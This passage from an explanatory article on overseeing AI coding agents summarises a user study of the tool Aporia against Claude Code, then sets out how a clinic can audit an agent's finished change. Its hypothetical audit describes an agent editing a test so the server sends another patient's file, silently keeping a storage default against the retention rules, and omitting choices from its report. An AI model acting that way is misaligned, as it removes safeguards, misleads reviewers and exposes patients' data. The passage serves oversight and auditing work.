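Kasibatla and colleagues tried this with 14 programmers. Each added two features to a program for managing academic conferences, one with Aporia and the other with Claude Code, both using the same underlying model. One task was to decide who could see which details of a submitted paper, which is close to the clinic's problem with patients' records.

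With Aporia, the programmers made about three times as many decisions as with Claude Code. Afterwards, they described from memory what their program did, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. On average, 4.7% of the rules they described contradicted the program when they had used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they had used Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but the finished program let them open the paper itself. The extra questions didn't noticeably increase people's ratings of how demanding the work was.

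The tests were less successful. Eleven of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests the tools wrote, and several treated them as being for the agent's benefit. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

The study was small, each task lasted only 25 minutes, and the researchers chose tasks full of open decisions. They don't claim the method suits small repairs. The method also depends on the tool asking the right questions. If the tool never mentions patients who share a computer, the Decision Bank will look complete without them. The clinic could reduce that risk by adding its own list of affected people to the goal.

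### Auditing a finished change

Even after the work is done, a reviewer can find out whether an agent stayed within its limits. Suppose the clinic has given its agent the written rules and then asks it for a page where patients can upload a photo of a rash before an appointment. Once the agent has built a working page, the reviewer has four things to do.

Before reading the agent's list of choices the instruction left open, the reviewer should write their own, so as not to overlook the same things. Comparing the instruction with the changed lines will reveal some of these choices. Accepting a default changes no lines, so the reviewer should also look up what each new tool or library stores, for how long, and who can read it. The record of commands shows anything the agent did outside the code, such as copying real photos to use as test data. The reviewer should report any omission from the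 agent's list as a finding.

For each choice, the reviewer notes whether the rules let the agent act alone or required it to report or refer the choice, and what the agent did.

| Choice | Treatment required | What the agent did | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the upload code into three functions | Act alone | Acted alone | Nobody needed to |
| Show the upload button below the appointment details | Report | Reported it | The developer |
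| Keep photos until somebody deletes them | Refer | Left the storage tool's default in place | Nobody |
| Leave in the location that phones often save inside photos | Refer | Didn't mention it | Nobody |

The last two rows need different remedies. The agent broke the clinic's existing rules on retention, and an automatic check might catch that next time. If the rules didn't specifically cover hidden data inside photos, the clinic should add a rule that does.

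To see whether the agent changed the tests, the reviewer compares the test files, build scripts and other checks with their earlier versions, then runs the old tests on the new code. Suppose an old test fails that checked that the server refuses a patient who asks for another patient's file, and the agent had edited it to expect the server to send the file. An agent sometimes has to change a test because somebody wanted the program to behave differently, so the reviewer should ask who wanted this change. If nobody did, the agent has removed a safeguard. For a new test, the reviewer can put back the fault it is meant to catch and see whether the test fails.

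For each referred choice, the record should show who decided it, when, and what question they were answering, as well as which agent and configuration produced the change. One approval for the whole change isn't enough. The developer who clicked "approve" on 30 files agreed to publish the page, but can hardly have agreed to keep the photos forever if no one had mentioned it.

A busy clinic doesn't have time to audit every change this way, but it can audit every change that touches patients' data and a random sample of the rest, including some where the agent reported no choices. When an audit finds a breach, the clinic also has to deal with what has already happened. Here, that means removing the locations from stored photos, including those in backups, and finding out whether any patient has opened someone else's photos.
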